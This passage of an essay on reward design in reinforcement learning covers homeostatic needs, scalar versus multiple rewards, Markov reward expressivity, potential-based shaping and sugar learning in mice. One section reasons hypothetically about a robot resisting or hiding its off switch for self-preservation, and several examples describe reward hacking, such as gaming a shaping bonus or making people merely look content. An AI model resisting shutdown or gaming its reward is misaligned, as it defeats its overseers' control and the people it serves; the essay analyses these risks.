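The brain also fits poorly with the view that all reward should come from bodily maintenance. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives, along with hunger and thirst. The Asterisk essay adds that evolution couldn't train animals by rewarding survival itself, since an animal can't learn from its own death. Animals instead get rewards for things that usually helped their ancestors, such as food, warmth and play.

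Those rewards are proxies, and they can fail like any others. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou keep to their old schedule and fall out of step with the plants' growth. People have a similar problem with processed sugar. So a reward that comes from a body can be as brittle as one a programmer wrote, once the environment no longer resembles the one that shaped it.

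### Experiments with agents that have needs

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews a growing number of machines that learn from homeostatic rewards. In one set of simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, much as the squirrel in *Reward is Enough* would have to learn to climb. This is some evidence that a few needs can produce varied behaviour, though it doesn't show whether rewards based on those needs work better than a fixed reward.

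Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, compared agents that had only a fixed reward with agents that also had needs. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It could see the squares in front of it, and the fixed reward was larger the sooner it reached the goal. Some agents also had three needs, which they could sense: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agents got extra reward for relieving them. In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero.

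| Reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and needs | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, with a free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Task and needs, with a reset that costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped a great deal in this task. Agents whose needs never grew back after relief learned about as fast as the others, so the benefit probably didn't come from the needs behaving like hunger. Metoyer concludes that the speed came from one-off rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, two steps towards the goal that a designer had chosen. In a second task, agents learned in every run, with or without needs, but they learned sooner with them.

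The reset result bears on a claim that homeostatic rewards are safe because they have a ceiling. The three needs started with a total drive of 0.75, so no agent could gain more than 0.75 from relieving them, however often it pressed the button. Resetting once or twice and then reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46 in every layout Metoyer checked. The agents mostly failed to discover this higher-scoring strategy and kept acting almost at random, so they hadn't found a clever way to cheat. Easy relief seems to have kept them from learning the task at all.

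These "needs" had little to do with a body, and nothing happened to an agent that neglected them, so the experiment tests the formula more than it tests Man and Damasio's argument. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) modelled something closer to a vulnerable body in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*. Their simulated forager died if its food or water ran out. It sensed hunger, thirst and suffocation through unreliable readings, and chose actions it expected to keep its body close to a preferred state. It survived 41 percent of the time when it concentrated on reading its most urgent need, and 20 percent when it divided its attention equally. Concentrating on the least urgent need was worse than either. But all the agents had the same preferences and differed only in how they sensed their needs, so the study didn't compare needs with a fixed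 reward.

Yoshida and Man asked whether an agent with needs would look after anyone else. One agent controlled the food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that couldn't get any. When the first agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it hardly ever shared. It still didn't learn to share when it could observe that its partner was hungry. It did share when the partner's drive became part of its own:

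D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

In a later version, the agent had to infer its partner's condition from outward expressions. The pair lasted about 340 steps when the agent only observed that condition, and about 2,800 when the condition also entered its reward. This clearly shows the difference between an observation and a reward input. It also means that having a body doesn't make an agent kind, since Yoshida and Man had to add the partner's needs to the reward and choose the weight of 0.5.

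### Whether it would resist being switched off

A machine that values its own survival has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Man and Damasio's proposal seems to give machines this reason, because it makes self-preservation their highest goal.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula doesn't automatically favor staying switched on. Suppose the kitchen robot has a full battery and the same drive function as the hungry animal. If it stays on, it loses a unit of charge, which earns −1, and then replaces it, which earns 0.9 after discounting, for a total of −0.1. If somebody switches it off and the scoring stops, it gets 0, which is slightly better.

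If the designers instead treat being off as a deficit of 10, the drive jumps to 100, and the robot would gain by hiding the switch. A designer who takes the comparison with living things seriously will probably do something like this, since death is the worst thing that can happen to a body. The risk depends heavily on how the designers score being off.

A robot without bodily needs could still have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it is rewarded only for cooking dinner, it can't earn that reward while it is off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can lead a machine to seek the same means. Byrnes says it isn't inevitable and arises most clearly in machines whose goals concern the state of the world weeks or months ahead. A need for self-preservation would give a machine a direct reason to avoid shutdown, on top of the indirect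 one that many capable machines would have anyway.

Defenders can reply that bodily needs have limits. A battery can be fully charged, whereas a bank balance can always grow, and Metoyer cites researchers who think bounded goals give a machine less reason to do anything extreme. A limit on the need helps prevent endless accumulation, but it does less to prevent stockpiling as a precaution. A machine that must never run out of power could always reduce its risk by adding another generator.

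Another reply is that the machine could share people's needs, as Yoshida and Man's agents did. Suppose the robot is filling the house with smoke, and switching it off would lower the household's drive by 100 while raising its own by 100. If the robot gives the household's drive a weight of 0.5, it loses 50 points by being switched off, so it resists. With a weight of 2, it gains 100 and lets them switch it off. The weight is therefore another exchange rate that the designers have to get right. A robot that judges people's needs by their faces could also raise its score by making them look content, as Byrnes warned.

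### Machines that manage without needs

AlphaZero and chatbots have no bodies to maintain, yet both are useful, so a machine clearly doesn't need a vulnerable body to do good work. Man and Damasio could accept this and reply that such machines pursue their designers' goals without caring about any of them. That lack of caring matters much more to someone who wants to build a machine with feelings than to someone who wants a good translation.

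A stronger version of their claim is that general intelligence requires a body, even if playing chess doesn't. Byrnes doubts this. He cites the author and poet Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who did acclaimed work despite lifelong quadriplegia, and adds that engineers could supply a virtual body or virtual hormones if these proved necessary. Nolan's case is good evidence that a person can be highly intelligent without being able to move freely, but it is weaker evidence about whether intelligence requires bodily needs, because he still had to eat and breathe.

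The brain may also be the wrong thing to copy. The Asterisk essay points out that nobody trains language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain trains itself, and that his account may be of little use to AI safety if such models turn out to be enough. Byrnes answers that they won't be, and that later systems will work more like brains. Even then, their designers would have to decide which drives to include, and Hawkins would leave out hunger and fear.

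If a machine has a body, there is a practical case for giving some weight to its needs. A kitchen robot that ignores its battery will eventually stop halfway through dinner. LeCun's design addresses this with a penalty for low charge, which doesn't require the robot to have purposes in Jonas's sense. But the guest with the allergy needs protection more than the robot does, and the designers could make the reward depend on the guest's health without giving the robot any needs.

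## Whether one number can express any goal

The kitchen robot's formula, Silver and Sutton's adjustable network and the hungry animal's drive all produce a single number. According to the reward hypothesis, a single number is enough to express any goal people might have. Critics think some goals can't be expressed as one number, however carefully a designer writes the rule.

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories of what the machine observes and does, and between gambles on those histories. For example, a household states part of its goal when it says it would rather have a guaranteed omelette than a soufflé that collapses half the time. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. They proved that some Markov reward matches a set of preferences if and only if the preferences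 meet five conditions.

### What the preferences must be like

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out four of the conditions in the 1940s. One of these, completeness, requires that the household can compare any two options. Given an apple and a banana, it must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Someone who can't say whether justice or mercy matters more, and doesn't think they matter equally, violates this condition.

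Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which numbers cannot represent. If a household prefers stew to curry, curry to pie and pie to stew, the number assigned to stew would have to be higher than itself.

Suppose the household likes curry best and toast least, with stew in between. Continuity requires that some gamble between curry and toast be exactly as good as getting stew for certain. If that gamble gives curry 70 percent of the time, and curry scores 10 and toast 0, then stew scores 7. A household that won't accept any chance of poisoning a guest violates continuity, because it considers any gamble that includes poison worse than toast.

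Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third possibility doesn't change which one is better. Suppose a household prefers a guaranteed omelette to an 80 percent chance of a soufflé and a 20 percent chance of no dinner. It then learns that power cuts will cancel dinner three times out of four, whatever the robot plans. The choice is now between a 25 percent chance of an omelette and a 20 percent chance of a soufflé, and the household switches to the soufflé. If no dinner scores 0, the first choice means that the omelette is worth more than 0.8 of a soufflé, and the second means that it is worth less.

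Lowering the score for a collapsed soufflé could represent ordinary caution, but no change to the scores can represent this household's choices. They are a version of the Allais paradox, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites as a reason that rewards cannot express some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues respond to research on human irrationality by separating people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. That response works for mistakes, but it is less convincing when people think such a choice over and still stand by it.

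Under the fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, an earlier event may reduce how much the household cares about later differences, by the same factor for all of them, but it can't reverse a preference. If stew normally beats curry by 4 points, that lead might shrink to 2 after a large lunch. A household that prefers stew to curry except when it had stew yesterday breaks the condition.

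When all five conditions hold, the value of a history is

value = reward for the first step + γ × value of the rest

This is the discounted return again, except that γ can differ from step to step.

A reward can still express the household's preference for variety if it can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the other four conditions are then enough, because each step can earn the amount by which it raises the history's value. If one stew is worth 7, two stews in a row are worth 9, and a stew followed by a curry is worth 13, then after a stew, a second stew earns 2 and a curry earns 6. Bowling and colleagues warn that a machine or person with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward.

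### Two tables that have to match

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They considered three ways in which a designer might state a task:

- list the acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy;
- rank policies from better to worse, leaving some pairs unranked if necessary;
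- rank the sequences of states and actions that could result, for example by preferring to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty.

For each of the three, they proved that there are combinations of task and environment for which no Markov reward works.

Suppose the kitchen robot lays two tables with either white or blue plates. It always goes to the first table and then the second, so its choice of plates doesn't affect where it goes next. The household will accept either colour as long as the tables match. A Markov reward can read only which table the robot is at and which plates it puts down, so the designers have four numbers to choose. Here is one attempt:

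| Policy | First table | Second table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White on both | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Blue on both | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| White, then blue | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Blue, then white | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two matching policies have a combined total of 10, and so do the two mismatched ones. This would happen with any four numbers. If white and blue earn p and q at the first table, and r and s at the second, then

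(p + r) + (q + s) = (p + s) + (q + r)

because each side uses every number once. If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatched ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies r and s by the same factor on both sides. (The original example requires different actions in the two states, but swapping the names of the colours at one table makes it the same problem.)

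The designers can fix this by making the reward also depend on the colour of the last plates the robot put down. The robot then gets 1 point at the second table if the colours match and 0 if they don't, so both matching policies score 1 and both mismatched policies score 0. The proof no longer applies because the reward for white plates at the second table isn't fixed. Bowling and colleagues credit the idea of building a richer state in this way to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*.

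So whether a reward can express a goal depends on its inputs. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards based on what the designer observes, so a person who looks at both tables could give the score.

An older paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, describes an algorithm that adds the necessary memory automatically. The designer writes a condition about the past in a formal logic, and the algorithm expands the state to include the information needed to check that condition. For example, if the robot should earn points for serving food only when it has washed its gripper since touching raw chicken, the state needs just one extra yes-or-no entry, which records whether the gripper has touched raw chicken since its last wash.

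Basing the reward on the whole history would mean keeping track of far more possibilities. With ten possible dinners a night, there are 10³⁰ possible menus for a 30-day month. Abel and colleagues give this rapid growth as one reason to doubt that such rewards are practical to learn from. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of the history the reward should depend on, and they can forget to include something, just as they can forget an allergy.

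Another of their examples specifies what the machine should do in a state it never reaches, and more inputs wouldn't help there. No reward can distinguish two robots that would behave differently only in a cellar neither ever enters. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two robots produce identical outcomes, so a goal about outcomes gives no reason to prefer one. The table-laying example is more serious because whether the plates match is a visible difference in the outcome.

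Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore isn't confined to a few contrived cases, but these results are little evidence of how often designers will meet it, since people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

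The 2021 theorem states only that some finite environments have a task that Markov rewards can't express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as if every finite environment had one. If the robot had just one table to lay, there would be no such task, because a reward could make white best, blue best or both equally good, which covers every possible list of acceptable policies.

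### Keeping the scores separate

*Reward is Enough* points out that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss some compromises between the objectives. They propose giving the machine several rewards and keeping them separate.

Suppose one dinner scores 10 for speed and 0 for flavour, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for flavour, and a third scores 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores and the weights add up to 1, at least one weight is 0.5 or more, so one of the first two dinners gets a reward of at least 5. The third dinner always gets 4, so it never wins, even if the household likes it best.

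This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single number can combine speed and flavour in other ways. If the designers multiply speed by flavour, the moderate dinner scores 16 and the others score 0. For a meal with several courses, calculating the product would require running totals of speed and flavour, so using one number again requires memory.

A single number cannot express some goals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a condition called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular disaster is worse than any safe outcome. Suppose a robot cook's designers score poisoning a guest at −1,000,000, a good dinner at 10 and toast, which is safe, at 0. If the good dinner has a 1 in 200,000 chance of poisoning a guest, its average score is about 5, so the robot serves it instead of toast. A bigger penalty reduces the risk the robot will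 accept, but never to zero.

They prove that two numbers are enough. The robot first compares the chances of avoiding the disaster and considers the quality of the dinner only if those chances are equal. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. With the usual kind of discounting, the robot can still find one fixed policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to act at random.

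Few households would want a robot that followed this rule strictly, because lighting the stove always carries some risk and the robot might never cook. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals like this may be uncommon in practice, and that a single number may be enough when designers know the environment and it doesn't change. For example, if risks in the kitchen came only in steps of one in a million, and dinners scored between 0 and 10, a penalty of 10 million points would make the robot always put safety first.

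Budgets cause a different problem. Suppose a household wants the most flavour it can get for an average of at most €10 a dinner. A feast costs €20 and scores 10 for flavour, toast costs €4 and scores 1, and leftovers are free and score 0. The household prefers toast to the feast because the feast is over budget. But if it eats leftovers half the time, the feast plan averages €10 and 5 points, while the toast plan averages €2 and 0.5 points, so it now prefers the feast plan. Mixing both options with leftovers has reversed the preference, which violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example.

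The household's best plan is to choose between the feast and leftovers at random, with equal chances. Assigning each dinner a single reward can't make this the only best plan. Its expected reward is the average of the rewards for always having the feast and always having leftovers, so at least one of those plans must do at least as well.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many biological needs resemble budgets because they set limits to stay within. They concede that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward, since the reward can depend on how hungry the animal is, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. This weakens one argument from Vamplew and colleagues, that brains can't be using a single objective because the value of food relative to other goods changes with circumstances.

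The same reply works for many household budgets. A family usually cares about what it actually spends in a month, not about an average over possible months. If it has €300 for thirty dinners, the reward function can take the running total as an input and subtract 1,000 points when the total exceeds €300. Thirty dinners can earn at most 300 points for flavour, so overspending is never worthwhile.

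Vamplew and colleagues also have practical reasons for keeping scores separate. If the household starts to care more about cost, a robot that has learned about cost and flavour separately can adapt quickly. It can also explain which trade-off led to a bad dinner. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could detect its uncertainty and ask a person, or shut down safely if there is time.

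Defenders of a single reward can reply that any agent must choose, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that a machine with several objectives needs some mechanism, such as a utility function, to decide between them. But choosing requires at most a ranking of the options, and a ranking can't always be expressed as one number. For example, a robot that follows Safety First can rank every gamble it faces, but no single reward reproduces its ranking.

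### Goods that people can't compare

People may not even be able to rank the things they value. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people can't measure on a common scale. Examples may include happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

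A small change to one option can show that people who can't decide aren't just indifferent, which is how defenders might explain their indecision. Suppose a household is torn between a grandmother's stew and a new dish that a vegetarian guest can share. If the household thought the two were equally good, it would choose the stew once it became one euro cheaper. If it is still torn, no pair of scores describes its preferences, because equal scores for the original dishes would make the cheaper stew better, and unequal scores would mean that the household preferred one dish from the start.

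The defenders' reply applies here too, because the robot still has to cook something. The reply is right about that, but it doesn't show that the household had a ranking. The robot could toss a coin, or ask the household to decide on the night. A reward function would settle the choice in advance, and a one-euro discount could then determine whether the robot favors a grandmother's memory or a guest's comfort.

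A better argument from defenders is that a machine with incomplete preferences can make itself worse off. Suppose the robot has planned the stew for €10. It can't rank the stew against the vegetarian dish, so it may switch to the dish. It can't rank the dish against the same stew for €11 either, so it may switch again. If it makes both switches, it pays €1 more for the same stew, though neither switch looked like a mistake. It could avoid this by keeping track of the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them, but its choices would then depend on its history.

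Completeness is therefore a reasonable requirement for a machine that makes many decisions quickly, but a much less convincing description of what people value. The game theorist Robert Aumann criticized the assumption in 1962 and developed a version of utility theory without it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks researchers to know which goals they exclude by using rewards, but not to abandon rewards.

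Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that evolution has no complete ranking, since there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. That may be true, but an animal never has to choose which species to be, so the example is a much weaker objection to a single reward for one animal or robot than to a single score for all of evolution. Hamidi and Deacon say they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

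### A reward that somebody could find

These theorems address whether a suitable reward exists, but designers also have to find it. Abel and colleagues describe algorithms that either find a Markov reward for a given task and environment or report that none exists. The running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In a shorter version of their paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they add that the algorithms can reveal when the chosen description of the state is too limited for the task.

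But the designer has to supply the task and an exact model of the environment. When the task is a list of acceptable policies, the designer must already know which policies are acceptable. Someone who knew even one acceptable policy for the kitchen could install it in the robot and skip the training. The algorithms are useful for studying what rewards can express, but not for working out what a household wants.

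Starting from preferences about outcomes is more realistic, since people can compare two dinners without knowing how to cook either. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building a reward from preferences that meet their five conditions. But in principle the reward needs a value for every combination of observation and action, and a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images. Nobody can ask a household about all of them, so designers have to generalize from a small number of answers, and the reward may be wrong about the rest.

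Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. They conclude that designers who are unsure which environment the machine will face may be unable to write a suitable reward. A company that sells kitchen robots to thousands of homes faces this uncertainty.

Even designers who start with the right reward can spoil it by adding rewards to make learning easier. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner earns a point for each minute gained and loses nothing for getting slower, the best plan is to slow down by five minutes and then win them back repeatedly, earning five points each time. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out what form such extra rewards must take to leave the best behaviour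 unchanged. In this case, the runner must also lose points for getting slower.

*Reward is Enough* uses a squirrel as an example. Vamplew and colleagues argue that we may be able to describe everything a squirrel does as maximizing a single reward for survival, but that this description doesn't tell an engineer how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

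## Whether taste, smell and other bodily senses belong in the reward

Even if one number can express everything the household wants from dinner, the kitchen robot's designers still have to decide which quantities that number depends on. Much of what people want from a meal is its taste and smell. A robot can use a sense for several purposes, only some of which involve the reward, so whether the robot cook needs to taste and smell is a separate question from whether its reward should depend on those senses.

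### What a sense is for

A sense can give a robot information that helps it act. For example, a robot can use a salt probe to find out which of two identical-looking pots of soup is salted. The reading can remain an observation and stay out of the reward, because the robot will learn to use it whenever that helps to earn its reward.

People can also value a sensation for itself. Most households would pay a little more for a better-tasting dinner even if it were no healthier or quicker. For them, flavour is part of the goal, so a reward that doesn't depend on flavour in some way is incomplete.

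The third job is to predict a later outcome. Milk that smells sour may make somebody ill in a few hours, and sweet fruit usually contains sugar. In the kitchen, the smell of the stew at half past six is a fair guide to what the diners will say about it at eight.

In a single meal, salt can be an observation, something people value, and an early estimate of a later result. The robot measures it to decide whether to add more, the diners enjoy it, and a very salty taste suggests that the dish may be bad for their blood pressure. Designers should treat these roles differently. The reward can leave out observations, but it must include what people value in some form. An early estimate is useful only if the later result can correct it.

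### A salt meter or a diner

Suppose the designers want the reward to depend on flavour. They could use a chemical instrument or ask the diners.

A salt probe responds within seconds, works on every pot and gives the same reading whoever eats the soup. If a cooking robot's reward is 10 points, minus 1 for each gram of salt per litre above or below a target of 7, the robot will learn to salt soup very accurately. But it will also earn 10 points for serving that soup to a grandmother who likes hers bland and would have given it 4. No improvement to the probe would reveal this problem, because her bowl has the same chemistry as everyone else's.

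Smell is harder to measure because it isn't a single quantity. An electronic nose typically has several sensors that each respond to many gases, and a program learns from examples that people have labeled which pattern of responses goes with coffee or sour milk. The device measures chemistry if the labels are the names of substances. If they are diners' ratings, it predicts how diners would rate a dish, much like the reward models used for chatbots, and it may be wrong about a dish unlike any they have rated.

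The diners' own scores are closer to what the designers want, but they arrive late. The robot can't tell from one score for a whole dinner which of forty steps spoiled the sauce. A guest may also mark the food down after a bad day at work. So there is a case for letting the diners decide what counts as good and using the instruments for quick hints during cooking. Research on mice suggests that animals do something similar with sugar.

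### Mice that can't taste sugar

The tongue detects sweetness at once, while the gut takes longer to detect what was eaten. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) separated the two signals by using mice without a working TRPM5 channel, which taste cells need to signal sweetness.

According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, these sweet-blind mice at first showed no preference for sugar solution over water. For six days they got the two liquids alternately. Afterwards they drank significantly more sugar solution than before, although they still couldn't taste its sweetness. The researchers repeated the experiment with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the sweet-blind mice didn't.

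The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in a region deep in the brain. In sweet-blind mice, sugar raised it and sucralose didn't. In normal mice, both raised it, and sugar had no greater effect than sucralose. So either a sweet taste or the later effects of sugar could raise dopamine.

Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues (2012), in *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling*, describe an adapted version of the procedure. They kept sweet-blind mice without food and water for 20 to 22 hours before each session. They then put sugar on the side of the cage that each mouse had initially avoided and water on the side it preferred, and offered one of the two for 30 minutes a day. Of the seven mice whose brain activity they recorded, five chose the sugar spout more than half the time in the final test, which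 is weak evidence of a preference because the group was small and the threshold was low. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports clearer preferences of 70 and 79 percent in two groups of sweet-blind mice. Mice that also lacked a particular type of neuron in the hypothalamus stayed at 50 percent, showing no preference.

Hunger may have strengthened these results, as Scientific American points out about the 2008 study, but the experiments are still good evidence that an animal can learn to value a food from its later effects alone.

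The mice did need a way to tell the liquids apart, and the position of the spout gave them one. Similarly, a robot cook without a nose or tongue can learn from diners' scores which recipes they like, because it can tell the recipes apart. But it can't work out from past scores which of two identical-looking pots it salted. It needs an observation for that.

### How the gut overrules the tongue

Mice with a normal sense of taste also change their choices with experience. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, offered mice glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K at equally attractive concentrations. The mice drank from both bottles at similar rates at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice that cannot taste sweetness made the same switch.

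Tan and colleagues then silenced brainstem neurons that respond when sugar reaches the gut. The mice still chose either sweet liquid over plain water, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. This is strong evidence that the immediate attraction to sweetness and the later learning to prefer glucose depend on different circuits.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the later signal to cells in the lining of the small intestine. They switched these cells off in mice with light from an optical fibre placed in the gut. The mice then took 58.9 percent of their drink from the sugar bottle, compared with 90.8 percent for control mice under the same light. The preference returned when the light was turned off.

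The route from gut to brain is less certain. Both teams found that the signal travels along the vagus nerve, but *Learning of food preferences*, a review, cites several studies in which mice or rats still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut their vagal connections below the diaphragm. Mice also learn to prefer fat. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, they first preferred a sweetener to a fat emulsion, but within 48 hours drank almost only the fat.

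It is also unclear how far the animal findings apply to people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* accepts that sweetness and calories can act as separate rewards in animals, but says the animal experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

### Liking as a first draft

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan offers an explanation of why an animal would have a quick signal that a slower one can overrule in his essay *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022). He starts from psychologists' distinction between "liking" and "wanting", which are in quotation marks because their meanings are narrower than the everyday ones. "Liking" is the immediate pleasantness of a food, which researchers usually judge in animals by movements of the face and mouth. "Wanting" is how strongly the food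 motivates behaviour. One can occur without the other, as when addicts crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

Dayan proposes that liking is an immediate guess about a food's long-run value, which for an animal means its nutrition. The gut eventually provides a better estimate, but by then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to work out which action was responsible.

He illustrates this with a standard learning rule. The learner keeps a value function, V, and at each step it calculates a prediction error:

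error = reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

It then moves V for the current state slightly in the direction of the error. In one of his simulations, an animal finds food on 30 percent of trials, and digestion delivers a reward of 1 ten steps later. After the first meal, only the state at the moment of digestion gains any value. Each further meal lets value spread back one more step, so the starting point can't gain any until the eleventh meal.

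Dayan then adds a quantity φ (phi), the estimate that comes from taste:

error = reward + [φ(next state) − φ(current state)] + V(next state) − V(current state)

If φ jumps from 0 to 1 when the animal tastes the morsel, the error is immediately 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the starting point gains 0.1 at the first meal. When digestion is complete, φ drops back to 0 and the real reward replaces it.

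In another simulation, Dayan compared flavours whose sweetness did or didn't match their nutrition.

| Flavour | Estimate from taste | Nutrition | What happens to the learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Fairly sweet | 1 | 1 | Reaches the right level quickly |
| Not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly and ends highest |

He says that, to his knowledge, nobody has run this experiment on animals, so the last column contains predictions. The mice that abandoned acesulfame K for glucose fit them well. The normal mice that drank more sucralose than water fit less well, because under the model a sweet liquid without nutrition should eventually lose its appeal. Six days may have been too short for that to happen, or sweetness may have some lasting value of its own.

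Experience can change how rewarding a taste is. An animal that falls ill after a meal may come to dislike the taste itself, even when the food wasn't to blame. Dayan thinks such changes are only partial, since experiments have found that learning from a food's effects in the gut changes how much animals want it far more than how much they like it. Taste may also help to end a meal. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* suggests that taste could provide an early estimate of how much an animal has eaten, because the stomach empties slowly.

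Even if Dayan is right about animals, designers need not treat flavour as merely a rough guide to nutrition. People may have evolved to like sweetness because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but they now enjoy desserts for their own sake. A robot that ignored its diners' enjoyment once it had their blood test results would have no reason to make nourishing food taste good. Whether flavour should count as an estimate or a goal depends on whose purposes the reward is meant to serve. The kitchen robot works for the household, whose members want to enjoy their food, so flavour should be one of its goals.

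### Paying the estimate back

Dayan's extra term is an example of potential-based shaping, the safe way of adding rewards to speed up learning that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999. Designers choose a number Φ for each state, called its potential, and add

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Dayan uses the version without discounting, in which γ is 1.

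Suppose the kitchen robot gets its real reward from the diners at the end of the meal. An odour sensor detects whether the onions smell good, which usually means a good dinner. The designers set Φ at 6 when the kitchen smells good and 0 when it doesn't, and they also set it at 0 once dinner is over. With γ at 0.9, the extra rewards are as follows:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward | After discounting |
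|---|---|---|---|---|
| The onions start to smell good | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The stew simmers | 6 | 6 | −0.6 | −0.54 |
| The robot serves dinner | 6 | 0 | −6 | −4.86 |

The last column adds up to 0. The robot got points early, as a hint that browning the onions was a good idea, and lost them when the diners gave their verdict. Dayan compares liking to a loan for this reason.

Whatever the robot does, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and after discounting the two cancel. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If all plans start from the same state and finish at a potential of 0, the extra rewards change every plan's return by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form changes the best policy in some task.

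A simple bonus would let the robot copy the marathon runner who slowed down on purpose. If the robot gets 6 points each time the kitchen starts to smell good, it can fry an onion, open the window, wait for the smell to clear and fry another. With shaping, the robot earns 5.4 points for the smell and loses 6 a step later. That loss is worth 5.4 after discounting, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the cycle. A bottle of onion scent wouldn't help either, because the robot would lose the points from the scent at dinner.

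The guarantee holds only if the final potential is fixed in advance. Otherwise, if somebody stops the scoring while the kitchen still smells good, the robot keeps points it should have lost. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which a robot that learns from a limited number of dinners may never find. Dayan's simulations show that a poor estimate can slow learning. When he made the taste signal fade before digestion was over, the learned value rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered. He adds that a misleading dislike could put an animal off a food before it has eaten enough to discover that the food is harmless. A robot whose odour sensor reacts badly to blue cheese might likewise give up on it too soon.

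### Scoring hunger and rewarding thirst

Shaping keeps the designers' reward and adds hints to it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked more broadly whether the score designers will use to judge a machine is also the best reward to train it with.

They use evolution as a model, since an animal's rewards, such as food, differ from its fitness, meaning its success in leaving offspring. The framework therefore keeps two functions apart. The fitness function scores the machine's whole history from outside, and the reward function supplies the numbers it learns from. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

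best reward = the r that maximizes the average of fitness(history of a machine that learns from r)

The average is taken over the environments the machine might face. The best r depends on both the learner and the task, because two learners with the same reward can end up with different histories.

One of their test problems is Hungry–Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one place and water in another. The fitness score counts only the time steps when the machine isn't hungry. But eating relieves hunger only if the machine isn't thirsty, and thirst keeps coming back after it drinks. The obvious reward is the fitness score itself, which ignores thirst.

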